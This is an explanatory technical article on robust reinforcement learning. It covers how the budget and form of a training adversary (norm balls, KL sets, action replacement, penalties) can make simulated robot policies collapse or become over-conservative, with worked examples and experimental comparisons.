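# Limiting the adversary in robust reinforcement learning so that policies do not become over-conservative

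## Training an agent against an adversary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers usually train these programs in a simulator because practice on a real robot is slow and breaks hardware. But a simulator only approximates the world. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting drop in performance from simulation to the real application as a reality gap. Robust reinforcement learning is one way to address this gap. A second program, the adversary, disturbs what the learner sees, what it does or how its surroundings react, and the learner has to earn its reward despite these disturbances.

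### The ordinary problem and the robust one

The learner, called the *agent*, is in some *state* at each time step and picks an *action*. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner used in many experiments, the state is a list of 17 joint angles and velocities, and the action is a set of forces at six joints. The simulator then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given a state, it gives an action or a probability for each possible action. The *return* is the total reward over a run, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows its policy.

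Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one environment, the *nominal* one. What defines that environment, for present purposes, is its table of transition probabilities P, which lists how likely each next state is after each state and action. The robust version replaces the single table with a collection of them, the *uncertainty set* 𝒫. In the notation of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the objective is

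$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

where π is the policy and R(π, P) its expected return when the world follows P. The inner minimum finds the worst table in the set for a given policy, and the return there is the policy's *robust return*. The outer maximum picks the policy whose worst case is best. A common way to build the set is to estimate the transition probabilities from data and admit every table within a distance ε of the estimate. That number ε is the *budget*, or radius. At ε = 0 the ordinary problem comes back.

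A three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how optimizing for the worst case affects a policy. From a starting state, the agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while the second leads to the good state with probability 1 − p and to the bad state otherwise. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If the nominal p is 0.7 and γ is 0.9, always taking the first action earns a return of 3.32. If an adversary can move p by up to 0.1, the first action is still the best choice, with a robust return of 2.84. If the adversary can move p by up to 0.3, p can fall to 0.4, and the first action guarantees only 1.89, while tossing a fair coin between the two actions earns 2.37 whatever p is. The robust policy is then the coin toss, which gives up almost 30 per cent of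 the return available in the nominal environment.

Larger problems need a method of solution. The standard one is the robust Bellman equation, which breaks the problem up state by state:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{P(s,a)\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here v(s) is the best robust return obtainable from state s. The agent chooses the action a, and the adversary then chooses the next-state probabilities P(s, a) from 𝒫ₛₐ, the part of the uncertainty set for that state and action. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P(s, a, s′). Inside the brackets, r(s, a, s′) is the immediate reward and γv(s′) is the discounted value of continuing from s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. It can be solved by starting from any guess for v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass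 multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The equation in this form assumes a *rectangular* uncertainty set, which lets the adversary choose separately at every state and action. In the three-state example, however, both actions depend on the same number p, which is why mixing them helps. In such cases, the maximum is taken over action probabilities instead of single actions. Nilim and El Ghaoui developed this kind of minimax dynamic programming in 2005, as did Iyengar, though Grand-Clément traces the underlying problem to 1973.

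### Where the adversary can act

A robot whose joints move continuously has infinitely many states, so a table can't list them all. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with neural networks, and the exact minimum with an adversary that interferes while the simulator runs. The adversary can interfere in three places.

An adversary on the *observations* changes the agent's readings but not the robot's actual state. A miscalibrated joint sensor has the same effect, and the agent then chooses actions that suit a state it is not in. An adversary on the *actions* alters the command on its way to the motors, so the agent orders a force a and the joint delivers a + δ. Actuator bias does this in a physical robot, and *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) lists it among the disturbances that simulators rarely reproduce. An adversary on the *dynamics* changes how the world responds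 to a command that arrives intact, as do wind, a shifting payload, or an icy floor where the simulator had carpet.

Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also count the reward as a target, but corrupting the reward is a different problem because it changes the task that the agent learns. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rates changes to the dynamics as a more realistic risk than attacks on observations or actions. That seems right for robots, because wind can disturb a robot without anyone gaining access to it, whereas a deliberate attack on observations or actions needs some access to the channel that carries them.

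Wherever the adversary acts, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it while the agent's policy is frozen, because the agent is then part of the adversary's environment. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this for disturbed actions. The adversary sees the same states as the agent, its action is the disturbance δ, with every component between −ε and ε, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

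### The standard training loop

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) introduced the training procedure that most later work starts from. Its premise is that errors in a simulator affect the agent like extra forces. For example, if real friction is higher than simulated friction, the difference acts as an extra force at the points of contact, opposing the motion. An agent that can withstand well-chosen pushes should therefore also cope with the wrong friction or mass, without anyone having to list in advance every parameter that might be off.

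The procedure is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. At every time step, the agent and the adversary observe the state and act. The simulator advances according to both actions, and the agent receives the reward r while the adversary receives −r.

1. Start both policies, each a small neural network, from random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary's policy fixed. Run the simulator with both players acting, record the trajectories, and use them to move the agent's policy towards a higher return. Repeat for a set number of iterations.
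3. Hold the agent's policy fixed. Collect new trajectories and move the adversary's policy towards a lower return for the agent, again for a set number of iterations.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle.

The adversary does not need the same kind of body as the agent, so Pinto and colleagues had it push on the agent's weak points. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, it pushes on the foot. On HalfCheetah it pushes on the torso and both feet, and on an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on a moving cart) it pushes on the middle of the pole. The adversary also has to keep learning, because an agent trained against a fixed adversary can overfit to that adversary's behavior, and random pushes seldom come when the agent is vulnerable.

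The adversary's learned pushes make physical sense. When the cart stands still and the pole already leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up even more to stay underneath. Pushing the other way would be less effective, since the agent could slow the cart.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts and compared them with policies trained with the same algorithm but without an adversary. They then changed the mass and friction of the simulated robots. The adversarially trained policies held up better over most combinations, which is good evidence for the premise, because the adversary had only applied forces and had never changed mass or friction. However, all the evidence comes from simulation, so applying it to real robots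 is an extrapolation.

The loop does not solve the robust objective exactly. Pinto and colleagues chose to alternate between training the two players because the computation needed to find the game's true equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Each player improves only against the other's latest version, and nothing ensures that the two learn at the same pace. Lee and Lee point out that the adversary can converge faster than the agent, and its disturbances then become too aggressive for the agent to learn from.

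### How strong should the adversary be?

Pinto and colleagues describe how training changes with the force available to the adversary. With no force, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the force increases, the agent trains on a progressively worse subset of possible outcomes. At very high force, the agent's experience is so skewed that learning becomes unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from completing the task. Some level of force is useful, but their paper gives no rule for finding it.

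The difficulty predates deep learning. Robust control, a branch of engineering, had long treated controller design as a game against the worst disturbance, and Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (presented in 2000, with a journal version in 2005) brought that game into reinforcement learning. An actor controls the system while a disturber works against it, subject to a penalty proportional to the square of the disturbance. Both the robust controller and a standard one learned to swing up a 1-kilogram pendulum with little friction, but only the robust one could still do it with a 3-kilogram weight and thirty times the friction. However, the robust controller needed more swings than the standard one under the original conditions, and Morimoto and Doya note that no suitable policy exists if the penalty on the disturber is too small.

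Force is only one part of an adversary's *strength*, which includes everything that determines how much harm it can do: how large and frequent its disturbances are, how fast they change, what it knows about the agent, and its objective. Training against an adversary that is too weak changes nothing. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that weak perturbations fail to move the agent away from the conditions it already handles. If the adversary is too strong, training can fail in two ways, which the literature often does not distinguish.

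*Training collapse* is the failure to learn any useful policy because the adversary has removed the reward signal. An agent that falls over on every attempt receives the same poor reward whatever it tries, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another. Lee and Lee attribute collapse to the adversary's objective. If the adversary is rewarded when the agent does badly and is not penalized for its own effort, it can keep making the agent do worse by pushing harder, and the updates stop converging to a meaningful pair of policies. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that HalfCheetah is less prone to collapse than other tasks, so its experiments on that robot could assume an adversary at full influence throughout training. Lee and Lee found that restraining the adversary helped most on a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode, and less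 on a single pendulum, where episodes continue regardless. Early endings plausibly cause much of the trouble, since they cut off the experience from which an agent might learn to recover.

An *over-conservative* policy is one the agent has learned successfully, but which gives up return in the conditions it will meet to guard against conditions it will not meet. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues show this in a small grid world where one corner holds a reward and certain cells end the run with a penalty of 1. Ordinary value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation by repeated passes, leads the agent to the reward. Robust value iteration with a large uncertainty set produces an agent that stays away from the path to the reward. This cannot be a failure of learning, because the computation works directly from the transition probabilities and involves no trial and error. Avoiding the reward is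 the correct solution for that uncertainty set, so the fault lies in the choice of set.

Whether a policy is over-conservative therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy. In the three-state example, the coin toss is reasonable protection if p can fall to 0.4, but over-conservative if p always stays between 0.6 and 0.8.

Collapse and over-conservatism can look alike, since the robot may just stand still in both cases, but their returns differ. A collapsed policy does badly both in the nominal environment and under attack. An over-conservative policy has a low nominal return but a robust return close to the best that its uncertainty set allows, so longer training will not fix it. The distinction blurs only when the adversary is extremely strong. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues imagine an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge while the adversary scrambles everything it observes.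 If a detour would lose only a little reward, a robust policy should take it. If the bridge is the only way, no policy can get across, even with unlimited training, and the agent has no signal to learn from.

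## How a strong adversary produces an over-cautious policy

Over-conservatism comes from the choice of uncertainty set, both how large the set is and what the adversary may do inside it.

### A budget larger than any real disturbance

The simplest cause is an adversary budget that allows environments more extreme than any the agent will meet. The robust objective scores a policy only by its return in the worst environment in the uncertainty set, so the nominal environment affects the choice of policy only through the set built around it. Suppose a robot's payload varies by 10 per cent in use, but the set allows 50 per cent. Training then optimizes the policy for a load the robot will never carry, and the policy gives up return on ordinary loads for no benefit.

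Designers have a reason to make the uncertainty set too large, because the guarantee no longer holds if the set leaves out the true environment, while an oversized set causes no visible failure. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) observes that research on robust optimization, the wider field of planning against worst cases, has focused more on making sets large enough than on the risk of over-conservatism. In its example of power planning, an overly conservative set can lead a utility to build infrastructure it doesn't need, at its customers' expense.

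*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies a common kind of uncertainty set, in which the adversary's budget is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Making an outcome with nominal probability p certain requires a divergence of log(1/p), which is 0.69 for one side of a fair coin and 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred mishap. Once the budget reaches log(1/p) for the rarest transition in the nominal environment, the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain at every step.

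Wang and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes a worst-path problem, in which the agent maximizes its return along the worst sequence of events that has any chance of happening. The nominal probabilities no longer matter, so a one-in-a-hundred mishap counts as heavily as a one-in-two mishap. The agent only has to learn which events can happen, not how often, so the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how precise the answer has to be. That amount grows with 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest transition, because seeing that transition once takes roughly 1/p samples.

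### A fresh worst case at every step

An uncertainty set can also be too harsh when every environment in it is plausible. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a pendulum whose motion depends on its mass and the length of its rod. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for the kind of problem the agent solves.) An engineer who is unsure of both values would put every plausible pair into the set.

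A real pendulum's mass and length stay nearly constant, but a rectangular set lets the adversary choose new values at every state and action. It can pick a heavy weight on a long rod at one step and a light weight on a short rod at the next, whichever does more harm. Each combination is realistic, but no real pendulum switches between them like this. Zouitine and colleagues write that the resulting policies are very conservative because they optimize for configurations that might not occur in practice.

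Rectangular sets are popular because they make the problem solvable. The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum at each state, which is valid only if the adversary's choices there don't restrict its choices elsewhere. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes them as an important class for which optimal robust policies remain tractable. For general sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

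Adversarial training can make the uncertainty set effectively rectangular even if nobody assumes rectangularity. Grand-Clément proves that when the adversary sees the current state and chooses again at every step, a policy's worst return is the same as over the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. The adversary in the standard training loop does this. Limiting it to realistic masses and lengths is therefore not enough to make the simulated pendulum behave like a real one, and Zouitine and colleagues note that the main deep robust methods still let such parameters change independently from one step to the next. This is a fair model of some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but a poor one of a mismeasured mass, which stays constant.

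Another example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how much an adversary gains from being able to switch between transition tables. An agent is in one of two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is for a step. It has only one action, so only the adversary has choices to make. One transition table sends the agent to the first state from anywhere, and the other sends it to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the first state, the highest possible return is 10. An adversary that has to commit to one table, or to one fixed mixture of the two, can reduce this to 4.99. An adversary that alternates between the tables can move the agent at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

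A small chance of interference at each step also compounds over many steps. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) uses an *R-contamination* set, in which the adversary picks the next state with probability R and the state otherwise follows the nominal transition probabilities. At R = 0.05, the agent gets through one step undisturbed 95 per cent of the time, ten steps 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred steps 0.6 per cent of the time.

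*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) shows that the best policy against such an adversary is also the best policy for an ordinary problem with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − R). The adversary always sends the agent to the same worst state, whatever the agent does. That possibility therefore contributes the same amount to the value of every action and cannot change which action is best. The choice of action depends on the nominal future, which is discounted more heavily.

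A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, by the usual rule 1/(1 − γ). With R = 0.05, the factor falls to 0.94 and the horizon shrinks to about 17 steps. The agent becomes over-cautious in that it gives up on distant rewards, expecting the adversary to intervene first. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same shortened horizon for a world with a failure state worth nothing, and stresses that the policy should still be tested with the original discount factor. The distant rewards the agent has learned to ignore therefore still count in full toward its score.

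Some experiments suggest that the shape of the uncertainty set matters separately from its size. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) attributed conservative solutions to treating the uncertainty in different states as unconnected. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) connected the states by making all transition probabilities depend on a few shared factors. In two numerical examples, the resulting robust policies outperformed policies from a rectangular set both in the nominal environment and in the worst case.

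### A task that no policy can solve

The third cause is an adversary so strong that it removes the reward. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the uncertainty set is so large that the worst-case value is the same minimum for every state and action. All policies then tie, including standing still, so even an exact solver has no basis for selecting the one that does the task. If a safe alternative has a worst-case value slightly above that minimum, the solver will select it instead.

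When an agent learns by trial and error, its training can collapse well before this limit. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues point out that the agent may also stay trapped in a poor region of the environment. To cause this, the adversary only has to block one passage, such as the narrow bridge with no way round, or leave no gap in the traffic on a highway.

### A bridge, a detour and staying put

A small example combines these causes. An agent chooses once, at the start, whether to cross a bridge, take a detour or stay where it is, and there is no discounting. Without an adversary, both routes are perfectly safe. However, both contain exposed steps, and at each one the adversary shifts probability ε from continuing safely to failure.

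The bridge has 3 exposed steps. Getting across pays 10 and falling costs 10. The agent survives all three steps with probability (1 − ε)³, so the bridge is worth

$$10(1-\varepsilon)^3-10\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^3\bigr]=20(1-\varepsilon)^3-10.$$

The detour has 5 exposed steps and gives a reward of 8 if the agent completes it and 0 if it fails, so its expected reward is 8(1 − ε)⁵. Staying put gives a reward of 1 whatever the adversary does.

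| ε | Bridge | Detour | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 1 | Bridge |
| 0.05 | 7.15 | 6.19 | 1 | Bridge |
| 0.10 | 4.58 | 4.72 | 1 | Detour |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 2.62 | 1 | Detour |
| 0.30 | −3.14 | 1.34 | 1 | Detour |
| 0.40 | −5.68 | 0.62 | 1 | Staying put |

The best choice changes from the bridge to the detour at an ε just over 0.093, and from the detour to staying put near 0.34. The detour overtakes the bridge, despite having more exposed steps, because failing on it carries only a small penalty. Staying put eventually becomes better than the detour because the risk compounds with each step. At ε = 0.34, a risk of about one in three per step becomes about seven in eight over the whole detour. The risk would not compound in the same way if the adversary could strike only once per trip.

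Whether any of these choices is over-conservative depends on the disturbance the agent faces after training, as with the coin toss in the three-state example. The next table shows the return for each training budget in a mild world, where the true ε is 0.05, and in a rough one, where it is 0.2.

| Training budget | Policy learned | Return at true ε = 0.05 | Return at true ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
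| Below 0.093 | Bridge | 7.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.093 to 0.34 | Detour | 6.19 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.34 | Staying put | 1 | 1 |

A budget that is too small or too large lowers the agent's return. In the rough world, an agent trained with too small a budget takes the bridge and earns 0.24 instead of the possible 2.62. With too large a budget, it stays at home and earns 1, which is more than it earns on the bridge but less than half of the possible return. In the mild world, a somewhat excessive budget sends the agent on the detour and lowers its return by 0.96, about 13 per cent of the best return. A budget above 0.34 lowers it by 6.15, or 86 per cent.

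The loss jumps when the policy changes, instead of growing steadily with the size of the error. Training with a budget of 0.10 or 0.33 produces the same policy and so the same return. Raising the budget from 0.33 to 0.35 switches the policy and cuts the return in the mild world from 6.19 to 1. A robot with continuous actions has many policies between crossing and standing still, so its losses may come in smaller steps, but a task with a few distinct routes can behave much like this one.

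The robust return does not show the jump. At the switching point, the detour and staying put both guarantee a return of exactly 1, so the robust return changes continuously as the budget rises. An engineer who watches only the robust return would see nothing unusual when the agent stops attempting the task. The jump would be immediately visible in the return at the disturbance levels expected in use.

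These figures also assume that the agent knows the value of each option, which a learner has to discover. At ε = 0.5 the detour succeeds on average once in 32 attempts, and at 0.7 once in about 400. Until the first success, the learner has no evidence that the detour yields any reward, while staying put yields a reward of 1 every time.

### The same effect in a grid world

The grid world of Schott, Gherbi and colleagues has much the same structure as the bridge, and robust value iteration again steers the agent away from the path to the reward. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal in the top-left corner gives a reward of 1, and penalty cells along the way subtract 1. Moves are deterministic in the nominal environment, so an agent can walk right beside a penalty cell without risk.

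The adversary changes where each move leads. Its budget limits how much probability it can shift and how far. Longer shifts use more of the budget, so pushing the agent into a neighboring cell uses little. The uncertainty set is rectangular, so the adversary can push again at every step. Learning errors do not cause the caution, and neither does discounting, since with a discount factor of 0.999 a reward 50 steps away keeps 95 per cent of its value.

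Schott, Gherbi and colleagues chose a rather large uncertainty set for this illustration, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. However, a rough calculation shows that even a weak adversary can cause it. If the agent reaches the goal with probability q and otherwise lands in a penalty cell, the attempt is worth about 2q − 1. Staying away is worth 0, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. A 6.7 per cent chance of a fatal push at each step is enough to keep the agent away from a path with ten exposed steps, and 3.4 per cent is enough with twenty.

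## Limiting the size of the disturbance

The most direct way to restrain an adversary is to limit the size of each disturbance. The measure of size depends on whether the adversary changes a sensor reading, a transition probability or a command.

### Norm balls and divergence balls

The usual limit on an adversary that alters observations is a *norm ball*. If the true state is s, the adversary may show the agent any reading s̃ with ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference. Most experiments use the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single component. Under this norm, the same ε allows a larger total shift when there are more sensors. For HalfCheetah, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* sets ε to 0.15, so the adversary can shift all 17 readings by up to 0.15 at once, a straight-line distance of up to 0.62. On Ant, a four-legged robot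 with 111 readings, the same ε allows a distance of up to 1.58.

An adversary that changes the dynamics must choose transition probabilities within a *divergence ball* around the nominal ones. Two common measures of divergence are the KL divergence and the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. An L1 limit of ε lets the adversary move up to ε/2 of the probability from good next states to bad ones.

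An L1 adversary can give some probability to a fall that never happens in the nominal environment, but a KL adversary can only make a rare fall common, because introducing a new one would make the divergence infinite. A KL ball around a deterministic simulator therefore contains only that simulator, however large the budget. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) avoids this problem by pooling the next states from several simulators with different physical parameters and treating the pool as the nominal distribution.

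### Replacing the action or blending it

It is often unclear how to choose a ball of transition probabilities for a robot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoid this choice by limiting the adversary's influence on the agent's commands. They define two models, each with a single parameter α between 0 and 1.

In the replacement model, the adversary's action ā replaces the agent's action a with probability α. In the blended model, the robot executes (1 − α)a + αā at every step. Suppose the agent's action is a force of 1, the adversary's is −1, and α is 0.1. Under replacement, the joint delivers −1 about one step in ten and 1 otherwise. Under blending, it delivers 0.8 at every step. The average force is the same, but replacement resembles a sudden push, while blending resembles a steady load such as extra weight.

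Each α implies an uncertainty set, so the engineer doesn't have to specify one. For the replacement model, Tessler and colleagues prove that this set is rectangular. The model resembles the R-contamination set, where the adversary picks the next state with a fixed probability, but it is milder because the adversary can only issue commands that the robot's motors could carry out. It can't send the robot straight to the worst state.

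The replacement model is also easier to solve. It always has a deterministic optimal policy, and Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that provably solves it in small problems. The blended model may require a randomized policy, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

The Hopper experiments used α values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They also varied the exploration method and the number of agent updates per adversary update, with five random starts for each configuration. The tests had no adversary and used robot masses that did not appear in training. The replacement model did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, and worse on either side. The blended model often did well, but its results followed no clear pattern, and slight changes to the settings could alter them radically.

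With α fixed at 0.1, both models beat the non-robust baseline on most other robots, even without any disturbance. On the inverted pendulum, however, the replacement model did worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to balance the pole at all. Either way, the best α can differ between robots. They also found that α alone doesn't determine the adversary's strength. Performance fell when the adversary received more updates than the agent, although the agent's smaller share of the updates may partly explain this.

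*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant that executes a + αā, which leaves the agent's own command at full size. The paper points out that disturbing actions can imitate only some changes in the dynamics. It also points out that if a deterministic adversary always pushes north in some state, the agent can learn to lean against that push and may lose its balance when the push is absent. Reducing α makes the push smaller but does not make it less predictable.

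### Disturbing actions without a second learner

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* limits the disturbance to a norm ball around the action. Alongside the usual value function, the agent learns a second one that assumes the worst disturbance of size ε at every future step. The method finds this disturbance with a few steps of gradient descent instead of training an adversary. It then updates the policy to improve a weighted average of the two values, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one. When the two objectives conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of each update.

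The table compares this method with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, and with the models of Tessler and colleagues. Each cell gives the undisturbed return, then the return under the strongest of four attacks. For the replacement and blended models, the table shows whichever scored higher.

| Robot | TD3 | Replacement or blended model | Adversary-aware TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
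| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |

On Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Hopper, the older models lose some return when undisturbed and gain some under attack. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they do badly in both conditions, which looks like training collapse rather than over-conservatism. These results are much worse than in the original experiments, so the outcome probably depends heavily on tuning and the underlying algorithm.

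The norm ball accounts for only part of the new method's advantage. Without the step that removes conflicts, the method's undisturbed return on HalfCheetah falls from 12,088 to 10,458. The method also has no second learner that could learn faster than the agent.

The same work trained Walker2d policies with different values of ε and tested them all at ε = 0.2. Training with ε between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the best robustness. Within that range, lower values worked better against weak attacks, such as random noise, and higher values worked better against strong ones. For this robot at least, the best training ε was equal to the size of the disturbance expected in use, or slightly larger.

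### The price of a KL budget

For a KL ball, it is possible to calculate what each increase in the budget costs. Take one state and action, with nominal next-state probabilities P₀, and let V be the value of the next state. The adversary looks for the distribution p that minimizes the expected value E_p[V] while keeping KL(p‖P₀) ≤ ε. The standard method replaces the limit with a price β for each unit of divergence:

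$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V]+\beta\,\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_0)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

For a given β, the adversary's best choice is to multiply the nominal probability of each next state s′ by exp(−V(s′)/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. This shifts probability toward low-value states. The rescaling constant is Z = E[exp(−V/β)], averaged over the nominal distribution. The resulting distribution p has divergence −E_p[V]/β − log Z from the nominal one. Multiplying this divergence by β gives a term −E_p[V] that cancels the expected value, leaving −β log Z − βε.

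At any price, this expression is no higher than the true worst case, because a distribution inside the ball never pays a positive charge. The best price closes the gap:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|P_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{p}[V]=\max_{\beta>0}\ \Bigl\{-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\bigl[e^{-V/\beta}\bigr]-\beta\varepsilon\Bigr\}$$

This is the *dual* form of the problem, which replaces a search over all distributions with a search for one number. Kim and Sreenath, who work with 1/β, train a small network to predict that number for each state and action. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) also train such a network in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*.

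The best β is also the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the budget ε increases. This is because ε appears directly only in the term −βε, and the resulting small shift in the best β has no first-order effect, since β is already at its maximizing value. Satheesh and colleagues extend the result to a whole run, where the robust return falls at a rate of γ/(1 − γ) times the average β along the worst-case trajectory. With γ = 0.99 and an average β of 5, raising ε by 0.001 at every state and action lowers the robust return by about 0.5.

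Suppose V is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the nominal value is 9. The next table shows the adversary's choice at three penalty levels.

| β | Probability of failure | Divergence used | Expected value | Expected value plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 8.45 | 8.74 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.408 | 5.49 | 7.53 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.958 | 0.57 | 4.49 |

A hard budget of 0.408 therefore gives a worst-case value of 5.49 and a best β of 5. The dual formula gives the same value, since 7.53 − 5 × 0.408 = 5.49. The worst-case value falls fastest when the budget is small. It falls at a rate of 20 per unit of budget at ε = 0.015, but only 2 per unit at ε = 1.958, because failure is already close to certain there.

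Kim and Sreenath prove that the gap between a policy's nominal and robust values grows no faster than the square root of ε. This also limits how much nominal return a robust policy can lose. Its nominal return is at least its robust return, which is at least the robust return of the best nominal policy, and the disturbance lowers that policy's return by no more than the gap. But the limit can be very loose. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, once ε exceeds about 0.0002, the usual derivation gives a bound larger than the maximum possible return, so it doesn't rule out an over-conservative policy.

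### A fixed price instead of a fixed budget

An engineer can also set β directly and drop the budget. The adversary then minimizes E_p[V] + βKL(p‖P₀), and the value it leaves is

$$-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\bigl[e^{-V/\beta}\bigr]$$

This is the dual problem with β held constant and without the term βε, which no longer affects any choice. In the example, the value falls from the nominal 9 to about 8.7, 7.5 and 4.5 for β = 20, 5 and 2. A larger β weakens the adversary, so the value approaches the nominal value as β grows. As β approaches 0, the value depends only on the worst possible outcome.

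At any single state, each budget in the example has a matching penalty that produces the same adversary. The two approaches differ when the stakes vary between states. Suppose success is worth 1 instead of 10, with the same probabilities. A hard budget of 0.408 still lets the adversary raise the chance of failure to 0.45. With a penalty of 5 per unit of disturbance, the adversary raises it only to 0.12, because failure does too little harm to justify a larger disturbance. If success is worth 100, the hard budget again gives 0.45, while the same penalty lets the adversary make failure almost certain.

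A penalty therefore avoids caution where little is at risk, but does not cap the disturbance where much is at risk. Its effect also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten without changing β makes the adversary much stronger, whereas ε needs no adjustment.

### Penalized adversaries in practice

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) adds an incentive for restraint to the adversary's reward. The agent steers a simulated car on an empty three-lane road, and the adversary disturbs acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum. In a zero-sum game, the largest disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice. Ma and colleagues saw training fail in three ways: the agent became too conservative, failed to recover from early crashes, or overfitted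 to an adversary that always pushed at full strength.

The adversary received a bonus of 3 per step for keeping the acceleration disturbance below its maximum, and another 3 for doing the same with steering. While the agent still crashes under any disturbance, a small disturbance does as much harm as a large one and also earns the bonus. As the agent improves, the adversary needs larger disturbances to do harm, so it has to give up some of the bonus.

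Judging by the reported rewards, this adversary seems to have been milder than intended. The car earns at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 for every step the car stays on the road. Forcing the car off the road earns the adversary 11 once and ends the episode, so it does better by keeping the car on the road unless the episode is nearly over. In the zero-sum game, by contrast, a crash both rewards the adversary and stops the agent from earning more.

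Ma and colleagues ran each policy 500 times under each of several test conditions, including heavy-tailed disturbances, a newly trained adversary and a car with slower steering. Only the combination of the bonus and fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behavior, beat ordinary training overall. The resulting policy had no collisions under the heavy-tailed disturbances or the new adversary, but earned slightly less reward in the tests with altered vehicles. Most of the other adversarial policies did worse on both reward and safety, so the bonus was not enough by itself. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also drops the zero-sum objective, but it adds constraints to the agent's training.

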